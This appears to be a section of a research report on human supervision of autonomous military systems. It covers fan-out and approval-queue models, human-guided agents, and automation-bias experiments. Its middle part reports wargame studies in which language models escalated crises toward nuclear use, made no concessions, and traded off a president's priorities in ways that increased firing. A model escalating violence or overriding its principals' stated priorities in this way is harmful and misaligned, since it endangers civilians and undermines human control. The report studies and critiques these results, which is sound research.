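The level of automation can also change during a mission, which is called adaptive automation. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo applied the four-stage model to US Army plans for supervising many robotic air and ground vehicles. An adaptive system that raises the level whenever its operator is overloaded leaves the operator with the least control during the busiest parts of a mission.

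### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise without the machines' performance falling. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably after the person turns away. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to restore acceptable performance.

Suppose each aircraft has a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15. One full cycle lasts 75 seconds and takes up 15 seconds of the operator's time, or a fifth of it. The operator can therefore supervise five aircraft:

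Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = (60 + 15) / 15 = 5

While the first aircraft works alone for 60 seconds, the operator attends to the other four and returns just as the first needs help again, with no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, three aircraft keep the operator busy 60% of the time and four 80%, so a cautious designer would assign no more than three.

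A team can have a high fan-out and still get little done. Olsen and Goodrich describe a simple robot that travels in a given direction until it meets a rock or a tree, then stops and waits for instructions. Slowing the robot down lengthens its neglect time, which raises the fan-out, but the robot then takes longer to reach its target. Trust also affects fan-out, because operators intervene sooner if they doubt the robot's abilities.

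Interaction time also grows with the size of the group. The operator has to choose which robot to help, understand its situation, plan a solution and express it as a command. The first two steps take longer when there are more robots to choose from and remember. If each aircraft beyond the first adds one second to every interaction, the operator in the example can handle four aircraft instead of five. Doubling the neglect time to two minutes then raises the number to six, whereas the simple formula gives nine.

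Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use the same idea of neglect tolerance to work out what an operator can do with the time a robot leaves free. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, apply the equation in reverse, measuring the fan-out and how long a robot stays active, then calculating the interaction effort. If a person can keep three robots going and each has a neglect time of 60 seconds, every interaction effectively takes 60 / (3 − 1) = 30 seconds, even though the measured time at the controls might be only 15 seconds.

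### Adding waiting time

Waiting could account for the missing 15 seconds. An aircraft may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add both kinds of waiting to the interaction time. With 15 seconds of waiting, the fan-out in the example falls from five to three:

Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 60 / (15 + 15) + 1 = 3

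They tried the formula on data from 12 people, who each supervised four simulated aircraft on a strike mission. The participants used one of four displays, from a plain table of times to a mode in which the aircraft armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Including waiting time in the formula lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the display, with the smallest drop in the automatic mode.

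Problems that operators had not noticed caused 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Waiting here includes the time operators spent working out solutions. One display warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators using it became fixated on improving the schedule and neglected aircraft that already needed help. Only three people used each display, so the experiment is better evidence that waiting matters than of which display is best.

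The formula counts every second an aircraft waits as a second of the operator's time. This is reasonable when the aircraft waits because an idle operator has overlooked a problem. But when it waits because the operator is helping another aircraft, the formula counts the same seconds twice, once as interaction and once as waiting. The formula also takes waiting time as given, although waiting time depends on the number of aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result only as an upper limit, but the double counting could make it too low to be one.

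### Approvals as a queue

A queueing model calculates the wait instead of assuming it. Suppose a reviewer clears an average of two requests a minute, and each vehicle sends one request every ten minutes on average. The simplest model makes these assumptions:

- Requests arrive at random, independently of each other, at a steady average rate.
- Review times vary randomly around half a minute, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution).
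- One reviewer takes the requests in order, and none expires.
- Vehicles keep sending new requests while earlier ones wait.

Let a be the number of requests arriving per minute, s the number the reviewer can clear per minute, and W the average time from sending a request to getting an answer. At any moment, an average of aW requests are pending. A new request has to wait for all of these and then for its own review, and each review takes 1/s minutes on average. This gives W = (aW + 1)/s, which simplifies to:

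W = 1 / (s − a)

| Vehicles | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average delay | Average number of pending requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 40 seconds | 0.3 |
| 10 | 50% | 1 minute | 1 |
| 14 | 70% | 1 minute 40 seconds | 2.3 |
| 18 | 90% | 5 minutes | 9 |
| 19 | 95% | 10 minutes | 19 |
| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Going from 10 vehicles to 18 increases requests by 80% but makes the delay five times as long. The basic fan-out formula does not capture this increase in delay. With ten minutes of neglect time and half a minute of interaction time, it gives a limit of 21 vehicles.

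The delay depends partly on how much the review times vary. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, the average delay with 18 vehicles would be 2 minutes 45 seconds instead of 5 minutes, but it would still grow without limit with 20 vehicles.

An overloaded reviewer can shorten the queue by reading less carefully. With 18 vehicles, cutting the average review from 30 seconds to 20 reduces the delay from 5 minutes to 50 seconds, but the reviewer then misses more errors.

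### What a veto is worth

Suppose the machines make 1,000 proposals and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors lets 20 through, while one who catches 20% lets 40 through. These catch rates are assumptions; experiments on automation bias measure how often real reviewers miss errors.

Reviewers also reject some good proposals. If the first reviewer wrongly rejects 4% of the 950 correct ones, 38 correct actions are lost, more than the 30 errors stopped. Let H be the harm from a wrong action and L the loss from rejecting a correct one. The review then gains 30H − 38L, minus the harm from any delay. If there is no delay, review is worthwhile when a wrong action is at least 1.3 times as bad as a lost correct one. For a reviewer who stops only 10 errors and rejects the same 38 correct proposals, a wrong action must be at least 3.8 times as bad.

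Delay matters most when proposals expire. Suppose each one expires after two minutes, and the reviewer still reviews every proposal in order, including the expired ones. In the queueing model, the share that expires before the review is finished is e^(−2(s − a)), or 14% with 10 vehicles and 67% with 18. As with a broken link, a system that requires approval drops the expired proposals, while one that only allows a veto carries them out. The table shows the results for 1,000 proposals and the reviewer who catches 60% of errors.

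| Arrangement | Wrong proposals carried out | Correct proposals not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 20 | 38 |
| Approval, 10 vehicles | 17 | 161 |
| Approval, 18 vehicles | 7 | 649 |
| Veto, 10 vehicles | 24 | 33 |
| Veto, 18 vehicles | 40 | 13 |

With 18 vehicles and a veto, the careful reviewer stops only 10 wrong proposals, the same number stopped by the reviewer who has unlimited time but catches 20% of errors. Someone who counted only the errors that got through could not tell whether the reviewer was careless or overloaded.

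With approval, the system carries out fewer wrong proposals as the queue grows, but only because it carries out fewer proposals overall. Among the proposals that expire, 19 are correct for every one that is wrong, so approval is better than a veto only if a wrong action does more than 19 times as much harm as losing a correct one. A veto is probably good enough for a search, where a wrong action may mean photographing a rock. But a wrong action in an attack may kill civilians, and many people would refuse to put a number on how much worse that is than losing a correct action. The threshold falls as the machines' error rate rises. If decoys made half the proposals wrong, approval would be better whenever a wrong action did more harm than losing a correct one.

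### When the person and the machine share bad data

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch each error. Suppose instead that 30 of the 50 wrong proposals result from a false satellite signal, which also puts the aircraft in the wrong place on the reviewer's map. Those 30 look correct, so the reviewer approves them. The reviewer catches 60% of the other 20, which is 12, and lets through 38 of the 50 in total.

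A second reviewer with the same skill and the same map would reduce the 38 errors to about 33, and no number of extra reviewers could bring the total below 30. If the map were accurate, a second reviewer working independently of the first would cut the errors from 20 to 8. When the data is bad, a separate source of information helps more than another reviewer. If a second camera let the first reviewer also catch 60% of the 30 hidden errors, the total would return to 20.

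Tests can miss this problem. If testers plant only errors that are visible on the screen, they will measure a catch rate of 60%, but the rate in actual use will be 24%.

### Supervising plans instead of vehicles

One way to ease the bottleneck is to have the vehicles coordinate the details among themselves and the person review each group's plan. Suppose the 18 vehicles form three groups of six, and each group submits one plan every ten minutes. If a plan takes an average of two minutes to review, the reviewer is busy 60% of the time instead of 90%. Under the same queueing assumptions, the average delay is still five minutes, because each review takes longer. If the reviewer can check a plan in one minute, the delay falls to about a minute and a half.

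Each intervention also affects more vehicles. If each vehicle's assignment independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 26% of the six-vehicle plans contain at least one mistake. Rejecting such a plan stops almost five correct assignments on average. The reviewer could correct the faulty assignment instead, but that takes longer, and changing one vehicle's task may change the best tasks for the others, as in the earlier example with three aircraft.

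Supervising through goals takes this further, since the person might tell a group of six aircraft to search the riverbank first and then review nothing until the goal changes. This takes very little of the person's time, but if they see one aircraft heading the wrong way, they can only change the goal for all six. A designer can keep individual approval for a few serious actions and let the group handle the rest. The length of the approval queue then depends on how often those actions come up.

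### Bunched requests and connected vehicles

Requests in real missions rarely arrive at a steady rate. If a sudden threat means ten vehicles need a decision at the same moment, the last one waits five minutes and the average delay is 2 minutes 45 seconds, compared with one minute in the steady model. In the experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, most of the queueing for operators with the schedule-advice display occurred in a few large backlogs late in the harder sessions, when several difficult replanning tasks arrived together.

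An opponent can create such a backlog by jamming the link. After a ten-minute interruption, ten vehicles have about ten requests waiting. The reviewer clears two requests a minute while one new one arrives, so the backlog takes around ten minutes to clear. With 18 vehicles, 18 requests are waiting, and the backlog shrinks by only one request every five minutes, so it takes about an hour and a half to clear.

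Software can put the most urgent requests first, but the reviewer then depends on how the software measures urgency. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a program that directs the operator to whichever robot is making the least progress. A robot with a broken wheel would keep taking the operator's attention, even if abandoning it was best. Decoys could distract a military reviewer in much the same way.

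The assumption that vehicles keep sending requests while they wait makes the model too pessimistic for some systems. Suppose instead that each vehicle stops until it gets an answer and only then starts the ten-minute average interval to its next request. With 20 vehicles, the queue no longer grows endlessly. The average delay is about 1.9 minutes, and 16% of the vehicles are waiting at any given moment. With 40 vehicles, the delay is about ten minutes, and the overload leaves half the fleet idle.

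The fan-out formula and the queue also treat the vehicles as independent. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article about the Australian Army's plans for combining swarms with human teams, argues that interdependence becomes more complex as a team grows and that one agent's error can compound as it spreads to the others. In the desert search, if one aircraft is lost, the other five have to replan. If each new route needs approval, the reviewer gets five requests at once. If the five aircraft submit one joint plan, the reviewer gets only one request but has to check whether all five routes fit together.

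Supervision is also harder when a group contains different types of vehicle. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulation, based on one developed at MIT, in which one operator supervises air, surface and underwater vehicles while several enemies threaten an asset at the same time. When switching between types, the operator must recall what the new vehicle can do as well as where it is. Interaction times measured with identical aircraft don't include this extra effort.

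## Simulations of AI agents with and without human guidance

The fan-out and queueing models include the supervisor's time but take the quality of the machines' decisions as given. Simulations can measure that quality. Two small studies from 2024 ran the same task with and without a person's guidance and compared the results. Other researchers have simulated crises to observe how language-model agents deal with each other without a supervisor.

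### What guidance added

The first of the 2024 studies, *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), asked 50 adults with no training in the method to coach simulated agents that learn by trial and error. The agents played bowling, a maze game with a hidden treasure, and a hide-and-seek game in which the agent chases a scripted opponent. The treasure game resembles the desert search. The agent sees only the ground it has already explored, earns 10 points for reaching the treasure and loses 1 for every step. Until it first finds the treasure by chance, it has almost nothing to learn from.

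The coach supplies the missing information by moving a mouse pointer over a window to continuously rate the agent's behaviour from bad to good. The software shifts the ratings by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time and adds them to the points from the game. Meanwhile, a second program learns to predict the coach's ratings. After ten minutes, the coach leaves and this program rates the agent for another ten.

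In the treasure and hide-and-seek games, the guided agents' success rate was up to 30% higher than that of agents trained with the same algorithm without guidance, and they reached the unguided agents' level in half the training time. In bowling, guidance made little difference, probably because every roll already earns a score.

Training each agent took ten minutes of one person's unbroken attention, although designers can copy the finished policy to any number of machines. The 15 coaches with the best scores on tests of spatial skill, reaction time and similar abilities trained better agents than the group as a whole. Zhang and colleagues also tried a hand-written rule that rewarded exploring and then getting closer to the target. They treat its results as an upper bound for their method, so a coach is most useful when nobody can write such a rule.

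The program that imitates the coach continues the guidance after the coach has left, but it also learns the coach's misjudgements. A successor, *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), also starts from real-time ratings but uses preference-based learning, which relies on comparisons between stretches of behaviour.

Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested guidance given at the planning stage, before a mission, in *COA-GPT*. At the US Army Research Laboratory, they had GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from 2023, draft plans for a battle in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river and take an objective from 17 enemy units. The model gave each unit one command at the start, and the unit followed it to the end, much like aircraft that continue with their last plan after losing their link.

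Without human comments, the plans made from written information scored better on average than those of every earlier program in the comparison. Two rounds of human comments raised the average and made the results more consistent. The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert who controlled the units by mouse and keyboard throughout the battle. A draft took seconds and a final plan a few minutes, whereas the strongest earlier program had to train on 112,000 simulated battles.

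The gain from guidance is less certain than it appears from these figures. Goecks and Waytowich gave the same two instructions as "human feedback" on every plan, so the experiment shows that the model could carry out a useful correction, but not that a hurried commander would think of one. Each version's 50 runs also came from only five plans, each run ten times in a game with little randomness, so the effective sample size is closer to five.

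The guided plans also lost more friendly units than the other methods did, while the expert lost the fewest. The scores only partly reflect these losses, because a unit earns 10 points for crossing a bridge and loses 10 if the enemy destroys it, so a unit that crosses and is then destroyed nets zero. Goecks and Waytowich suspect that the losses came from giving commands only once. If so, continuous control would be valuable, but the comparison with the expert can't isolate its effect, because the expert was a person and could also revise orders. Limiting the expert to a single set of opening commands would separate the two effects.

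### Language models in simulated crises

The enemy in that battle held fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol. Three other studies put language models in fictional crises, where each side responds to the others. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight fictional nations, each run by an agent. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to teams of national-security experts and to language models imitating such teams. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) made newer models the leaders of two rival nuclear powers.

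| Study | Players | Games | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Eight nations, all run by the same model: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat or GPT-4-Base | 10 for each model in each of three scenarios | 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack, over 14 days |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 48 teams of experts (214 people), and teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o | One per human team, 80 per model and set-up | 21 actions over two moves |
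| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in pairs | 21 | 30 steps, from surrender to full nuclear war, over at most 40 turns |

Rivera and colleagues gave each action points for severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for ordinary business, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. A nation's daily score was the total for its actions. In a scenario with no triggering event, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 at the start to 26.02 at the end, with a little over one nuclear attack per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched no nuclear attacks in 30 games each. No model de-escalated to a statistically significant degree in any scenario, and all of them built up their armed forces even though they could have disarmed.

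The average score is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, because 15 acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear attack. In the scenario without a trigger, GPT-3.5 averaged 20.87 and GPT-4-Base, which lacks the usual training in safety and following instructions, averaged 19.10, but GPT-4-Base launched 17 times as many nuclear attacks as GPT-3.5. GPT-4 averaged 9.78 without any violence. By the published counts, non-violent escalation contributed about 4 of those points and posturing contributed the rest.

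Rivera and colleagues had no human players, so their games cannot show whether people would have been more restrained. Lamparth and colleagues compared people with AI models, which makes it possible to examine that question for one scenario. In it, a US carrier group faces Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan, and each team recommends when to open fire and how to use a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the team plans its response.

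GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models were less like the experts. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o made more use of the AI weapon, though only for targeting. Payne cites this study as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than people, but these mixed results don't support so strong a claim.

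None of the three studies let a person approve or veto an agent's moves. Lamparth and colleagues came closest to testing human guidance when they ran the models with and without the president's priorities. These were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis. With the priorities, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often and was more likely to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically. GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to choose certain options for holding fire.

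The models escalated more when their instructions included avoiding escalation as the third goal. They may have given most weight to the first goal, protecting the crews. This is a problem for controlling agents through the commander's intent, because a list of goals leaves the agent to decide how to trade one off against another. Describing every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team did.

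Payne's newer models went much further up the ladder. In each turn, both leaders declared an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice, and the action did not have to match the declared intention. In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the step for limited nuclear use or a higher one. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but two of the higher steps are threats against cities or preparations for a strike, so the figure may include games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. In roughly 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight available concessions.

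Time pressure had the most striking effect. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every match against another model, and its median peak escalation was 175 on Payne's scale, on which full nuclear war is 1,000. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight matches and its median peak was 900. Its opponents had often expected its earlier restraint to continue. An armed force could make the same mistake if it tested such a model only in exercises without deadlines, and Payne recommends testing models under different time limits.

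### Escalation that nobody asked for

AI agents can drive each other into an arms race even if every agent has a defensive goal. Suppose two nations each tell their agent to keep the country safe, and each agent takes this to mean having forces 10% larger than the other side had the day before. Both sides start with 100 units. Each has 110 after one day, 121 after two and about 380 after 14. The same thing happens if each agent aims only to match the other side but overestimates the other side's forces by 10%. If each agent instead aimed for 10% less than the other side had, each side would have about 23 units after 14 days.

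A human officer in the loop might approve every step of this, because each request is for a modest increase and cites a real increase by the other side. The officer would have to look at the whole sequence, and at how the other side was reacting to it, to see that the requests were helping to cause the threat they described.

Threats can have a similar effect. In Payne's games, the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. More typically, a threat meant to make the other side back down tended to provoke a more severe reply. Accidents made intentions harder to read, because the game sometimes replaced an action with a more severe one and notified only the side that had acted.

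The best evidence that the opponent matters comes from a scenario in which allies are watching for signs of weakness. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same scenario, the game escalated to a nuclear attack on a military base. GPT-5.2 itself never went further than a nuclear demonstration, so most of the extra escalation came from Claude. Each pairing played this scenario only once, so chance may explain some of the difference.

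In the games of Rivera and colleagues, some of the escalation cannot have come from interaction, because average scores were already positive after the first turn, before any agent had seen what the others would do. The later rise in GPT-3.5's score looks more like agents escalating in response to each other, but most of the increases between the start and end of the games were not statistically significant. A cleaner test would surround one agent with seven scripted nations that never arm or threaten anyone, because interaction could not be the cause if that agent still escalated.

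### Rules that reward escalation

A game's rules can also produce escalation. In Payne's game, the side that takes the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins outright. Fighting reduces both sides' forces, but the rules impose no other penalty for destruction unless both sides choose full nuclear war at the same time. A side that makes a concession can only lose territory by it. The models received descriptions of the actions instead of their numerical values, but they could track the balance of territory from turn to turn.

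Payne is puzzled that the models made no concessions. He suggests that training makes capitulation harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules gave a player trying to win no reason to concede. Simulations that gave both sides credit for a negotiated settlement would help show which explanation is right.

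The menu of options is a less convincing explanation. It has 21 steps that escalate, one that restores the original positions and eight that concede something. A player choosing at random would concede 27% of the time, so the shortage of peaceful options can't explain why there were no concessions.

Some of the briefings also pushed the leaders towards war. According to one, whoever struck first would probably survive, and failing to act pre-emptively meant certain destruction. According to another, defeat would mean imprisonment or execution for the leadership, and "all options must be considered". Full nuclear war occurred three times, all in these two scenarios. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and an accident escalated it to full nuclear war.

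Accidents in the game only made actions more severe. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, depending on the risk of miscalculation. At 10%, a side that takes ten such actions has a 65% chance of at least one accident. In a real crisis, an accident could also leave the situation calmer than the leader intended, for example if a weapon failed to fire or an order arrived too late.

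These features also complicate the finding about deadlines. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the games with time limits also had different stakes. He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadline mattered. A contest over mineral deposits supports his argument, because GPT-5.2 still went as far as a limited nuclear strike in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in another, although national survival was not at stake. Yet that contest was winner-takes-all, which made it worse to be behind at the end. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate the effect of the deadline from that of the stakes.

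The other two studies have milder versions of the problem. Rivera and colleagues gave some nations the goal of changing the world order and others the goal of preserving it, so even their "neutral" scenario, which had no triggering event, contained a conflict. Lamparth and colleagues measured aggressiveness by subtracting the number of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones. This score rose when they had the models simulate a longer discussion among team members, but the total number of actions also rose, which may explain part of the increase.

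Rivera and colleagues cite a precedent from before language models. Emery (2021) found that heavily computerised wargames were more likely to lead to nuclear use. He suspected that the computer models left out reasons for restraint, such as the moral weight of using nuclear weapons. A game that leaves out those reasons may produce the same result whichever agents play it.

### How far the results carry over

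Rivera and colleagues accept that their prompts probably affected the results and that different ones could have made the agents more or less escalatory, but they argue that real users would also give an agent goals and a history. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), which cites both of the 2024 crisis studies, examines how to limit such escalation.

Payne considers the objection that his Cold War setting primed the models. He answers that some historical context is useful, that the models played both sides, and that they behaved very differently under the same briefings. That last point is a good reason to think that the models differ, but it is a weaker defence of the overall level of escalation, because a warlike briefing could push all three models in the same direction.

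Some of the personality that Payne describes also came from the briefings. He calls Gemini "the Madman", partly because it described unpredictability as a strategy. But the profile of one of the two leaders already called him unpredictable and his style "intuitive with bravado", a phrase that Gemini repeated about itself. The profile is not the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 never presented unpredictability as a strategy. In an earlier tournament, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros also found Gemini ruthless and OpenAI's models cooperative, across nearly 32,000 decisions in an abstract game of cooperation and betrayal. That sample is much larger than 21 crises, but it comes from the same research programme and an older generation of models.

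The lists of actions are also unrealistic because a real government can delay, ask for clarification, consult its allies or invent a compromise that isn't listed. Rivera and colleagues concede that actions in their simulation took effect immediately and that the simulated nations had simplified histories and aims. They present their study as a proof of concept. These simplifications make the rates of nuclear use poor forecasts, but the games can still reveal failures, such as a model that stops showing restraint near a deadline.

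The models in all three studies are also out of date, as Payne expected his would soon be. Newer models might behave better, but the studies show no steady improvement. GPT-4 escalated less than GPT-3.5 in one game, GPT-4o matched the experts on fewer actions than either of those models in another, and the 2026 models readily reached nuclear thresholds in a third. Because the games had different rules, they cannot show that models are getting worse either. To measure a trend, researchers would have to rerun an old game, unchanged, with current models.

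Finally, decisions in a simulation put no lives at risk, which may affect how the agents behave. Rivera and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by telling the agents that their actions had real consequences and not mentioning that the world was simulated. Payne argues that language models may lack fear, which he thinks restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. The experts in the study by Lamparth and colleagues faced no real danger either, so comparing them with the models is fairer than comparing a model with a president. But this comparison cannot show how the experts or the models would behave in a war.

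## Experiments on trust, workload and performance

The earlier model of a human reviewer used assumed figures for how many of a machine's errors a person catches. Measuring them requires experiments with people, and researchers have run two kinds. In laboratory tasks, people operate a simulated team of machines while researchers record how the mission goes. In survey experiments, people make a judgment about a described scenario, such as whether an aircraft in a picture is hostile, and then decide whether to take a machine's advice. Laboratory tasks are closer to a supervisor's real work but often involve only a few dozen people. Surveys can reach thousands, though each person spends only a few minutes on them.

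Both kinds test for two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Someone with calibrated trust avoids both by relying on a system as much as its reliability in the case at hand justifies.

### An agent between the operator and the robots

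One person can supervise only a limited number of robots, so the US Army Research Laboratory tested a software agent, RoboLeader, that supervises the robots while the operator supervises the agent. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) reviews these experiments, which simulated missions including surveillance, policing and convoys. Across the studies, researchers varied how often the agent was wrong, what kind of mistakes it made, how much autonomy it had and how much it explained.

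In the convoy experiments, the operator looked after an uncrewed ground vehicle, an uncrewed aircraft and a crewed vehicle, while also watching for threats all around their own vehicle. When something unexpected happened, the agent suggested a new route. A short written reason for the suggestion reduced misuse of the agent, which in this field means relying on it when one should not. Operators performed worse when they were given more information than they needed. The summary of these studies omits the number of participants and the size of the effects.

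Participants' video game experience, spatial ability and confidence in their ability to concentrate affected the results throughout the programme. Barnes and colleagues conclude that training and decision aids should fit the individual. Spatial ability also seemed to matter for the amateur coaches in the GUIDE experiment.

In this research, transparency means showing the operator what an agent plans, why, and how uncertain it is. In the desert search, an agent might recommend sending one aircraft to the riverbank. A fuller display would add that a photograph shows tyre tracks there, and an even fuller one would add that the tracks may be a week old. The possible age of the tracks is probably the most useful detail to a supervisor, because it gives a reason to reject the recommendation.

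An explanation can also raise trust without improving judgment. Suppose operators accept 70% of an agent's good plans and 30% of its bad ones, and a persuasive display raises these rates to 90% and 50%. If 80 plans in 100 are good, the operators' correct decisions rise from 70 to 82. If only half the plans are good, as could happen in the field because of decoys, the number stays at 70, because operators accept one extra bad plan for each extra good one. An experiment in which the agent is usually right would therefore show that the display helps, although the gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad plans is still 40 percentage points.

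### Steering a swarm or giving it tasks

Experiments on swarms have varied how much control the person keeps. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), participants moved a swarm using a single robot that herded it like a sheepdog. In one condition they steered the robot directly, and in the other they chose from ready-made manoeuvres for it to carry out.

Participants performed better with the ready-made manoeuvres. When they steered directly, their results also varied more between kinds of swarm, and some swarms held together so loosely that they broke into smaller groups. Several participants described the more autonomous robot as a "helper". They also found situations that its manoeuvres handled badly, such as a split swarm or too tight a turn, and proposed hybrids that would let them take over. The idea is sensible, but the experiment compared only the two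 fixed levels of autonomy and did not test a hybrid.

In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), participants used a tablet to guide a swarm in a search for one target and to mark hazardous areas that the swarm did not know about. The score depended on how close the robots came to the target. The study measured situation awareness both objectively and through participants' own ratings. Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is going on and what is likely to happen next. Using both measures is wise because a supervisor can feel well informed while looking at a map that a false satellite signal has shifted.

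Workload can change from minute to minute. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers, both experts and non-experts, planned a swarm's work by hand and with a language model. After each trial they rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. They felt less pressure when a planned sequence of tasks ran without their intervention, and more when a sequence failed and they had to go back to the language model.

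An average over the session would hide this difference. Bad moments matter more than the average for someone who supervises several groups of machines, because failures that happen together cause the backlogs that the queueing model predicts.

### What happens when the automation fails

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that more automation improves performance in normal operation but makes it worse when the automation breaks down. This trade-off is called the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended the finding against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where "DOA" stands for "degree of automation".

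Because the experiments measured such different things, the meta-analysis compared rankings. The researchers ordered the versions of each system from least to most automated and checked whether the results rose or fell as automation increased. A correlation of 1 means every step up in automation raised the result, and −1 means every step up lowered it.

| What the experiments measured | Average correlation with more automation | Experiments that agree with the average |
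|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 | 12 of 16 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | −0.34 | 5 of 9 |
| Workload, as people rate it | −0.24 | 6 of 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 5 of 11 |

The benefit in routine work is the best supported of these results. The evidence that automation harms recovery comes from only nine experiments. The workload result is weaker than a designer might expect, because in two experiments people felt busier with more automation. Research on partly automated cars is also divided. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe some earlier studies that found partial automation left drivers with a poor level of workload and others that found workload much the same as in manual driving.

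The meta-analysis found that the main danger arises when automation goes from analysing information to choosing the action. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the correlation was 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with recovery. Only two of the six measured recovery, so the second figure is much less reliable than it looks. The reasoning behind it is still plausible. A supervisor who picks an aircraft to send to the riverbank has to know where all the aircraft are, while one who watches the software pick may not know and may discover this only when the software stops.

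Later researchers disagree about whether the trade-off exists in complex work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had expert operators perform realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room, and did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues answer that the study found no effect of the degree of automation but did not properly test the lumberjack effect. In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex technologies differ in kind from simple ones, so experimental data cannot reliably predict how people will perform with them.

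This answer has some merit, since there can be no trade-off if automation brings no benefit in routine work. But it leaves the effect unproven for experienced crews on complex equipment, the case that matters most to armed forces. Of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, 14 used students and only three used experts.

### Nine countries judge an aircraft

Survey experiments have mostly tested whether people accept a machine's advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Respondents had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, the kind of judgment that went wrong in the 2003 Patriot missile accidents.

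After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and the picture hid some of the identifying features. In most rounds, a "team member" then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The survey described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

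People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It rose to 25% as knowledge and experience increased, then fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. On this account, beginners distrust the algorithm, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot can tell when to question it.

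The rise is better supported than the fall. These rates come from a curve fitted to a background score between 0 and 1, and three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31. By the published coefficients, the curve peaks at 0.42 and reaches 16% only at a score of 1. Nobody scored above 0.90, where the curve gives about 19%, almost the same as for beginners. The raw averages also peak near the middle of the sample and then decline, so the rate probably falls, but by less than the headline figures imply.

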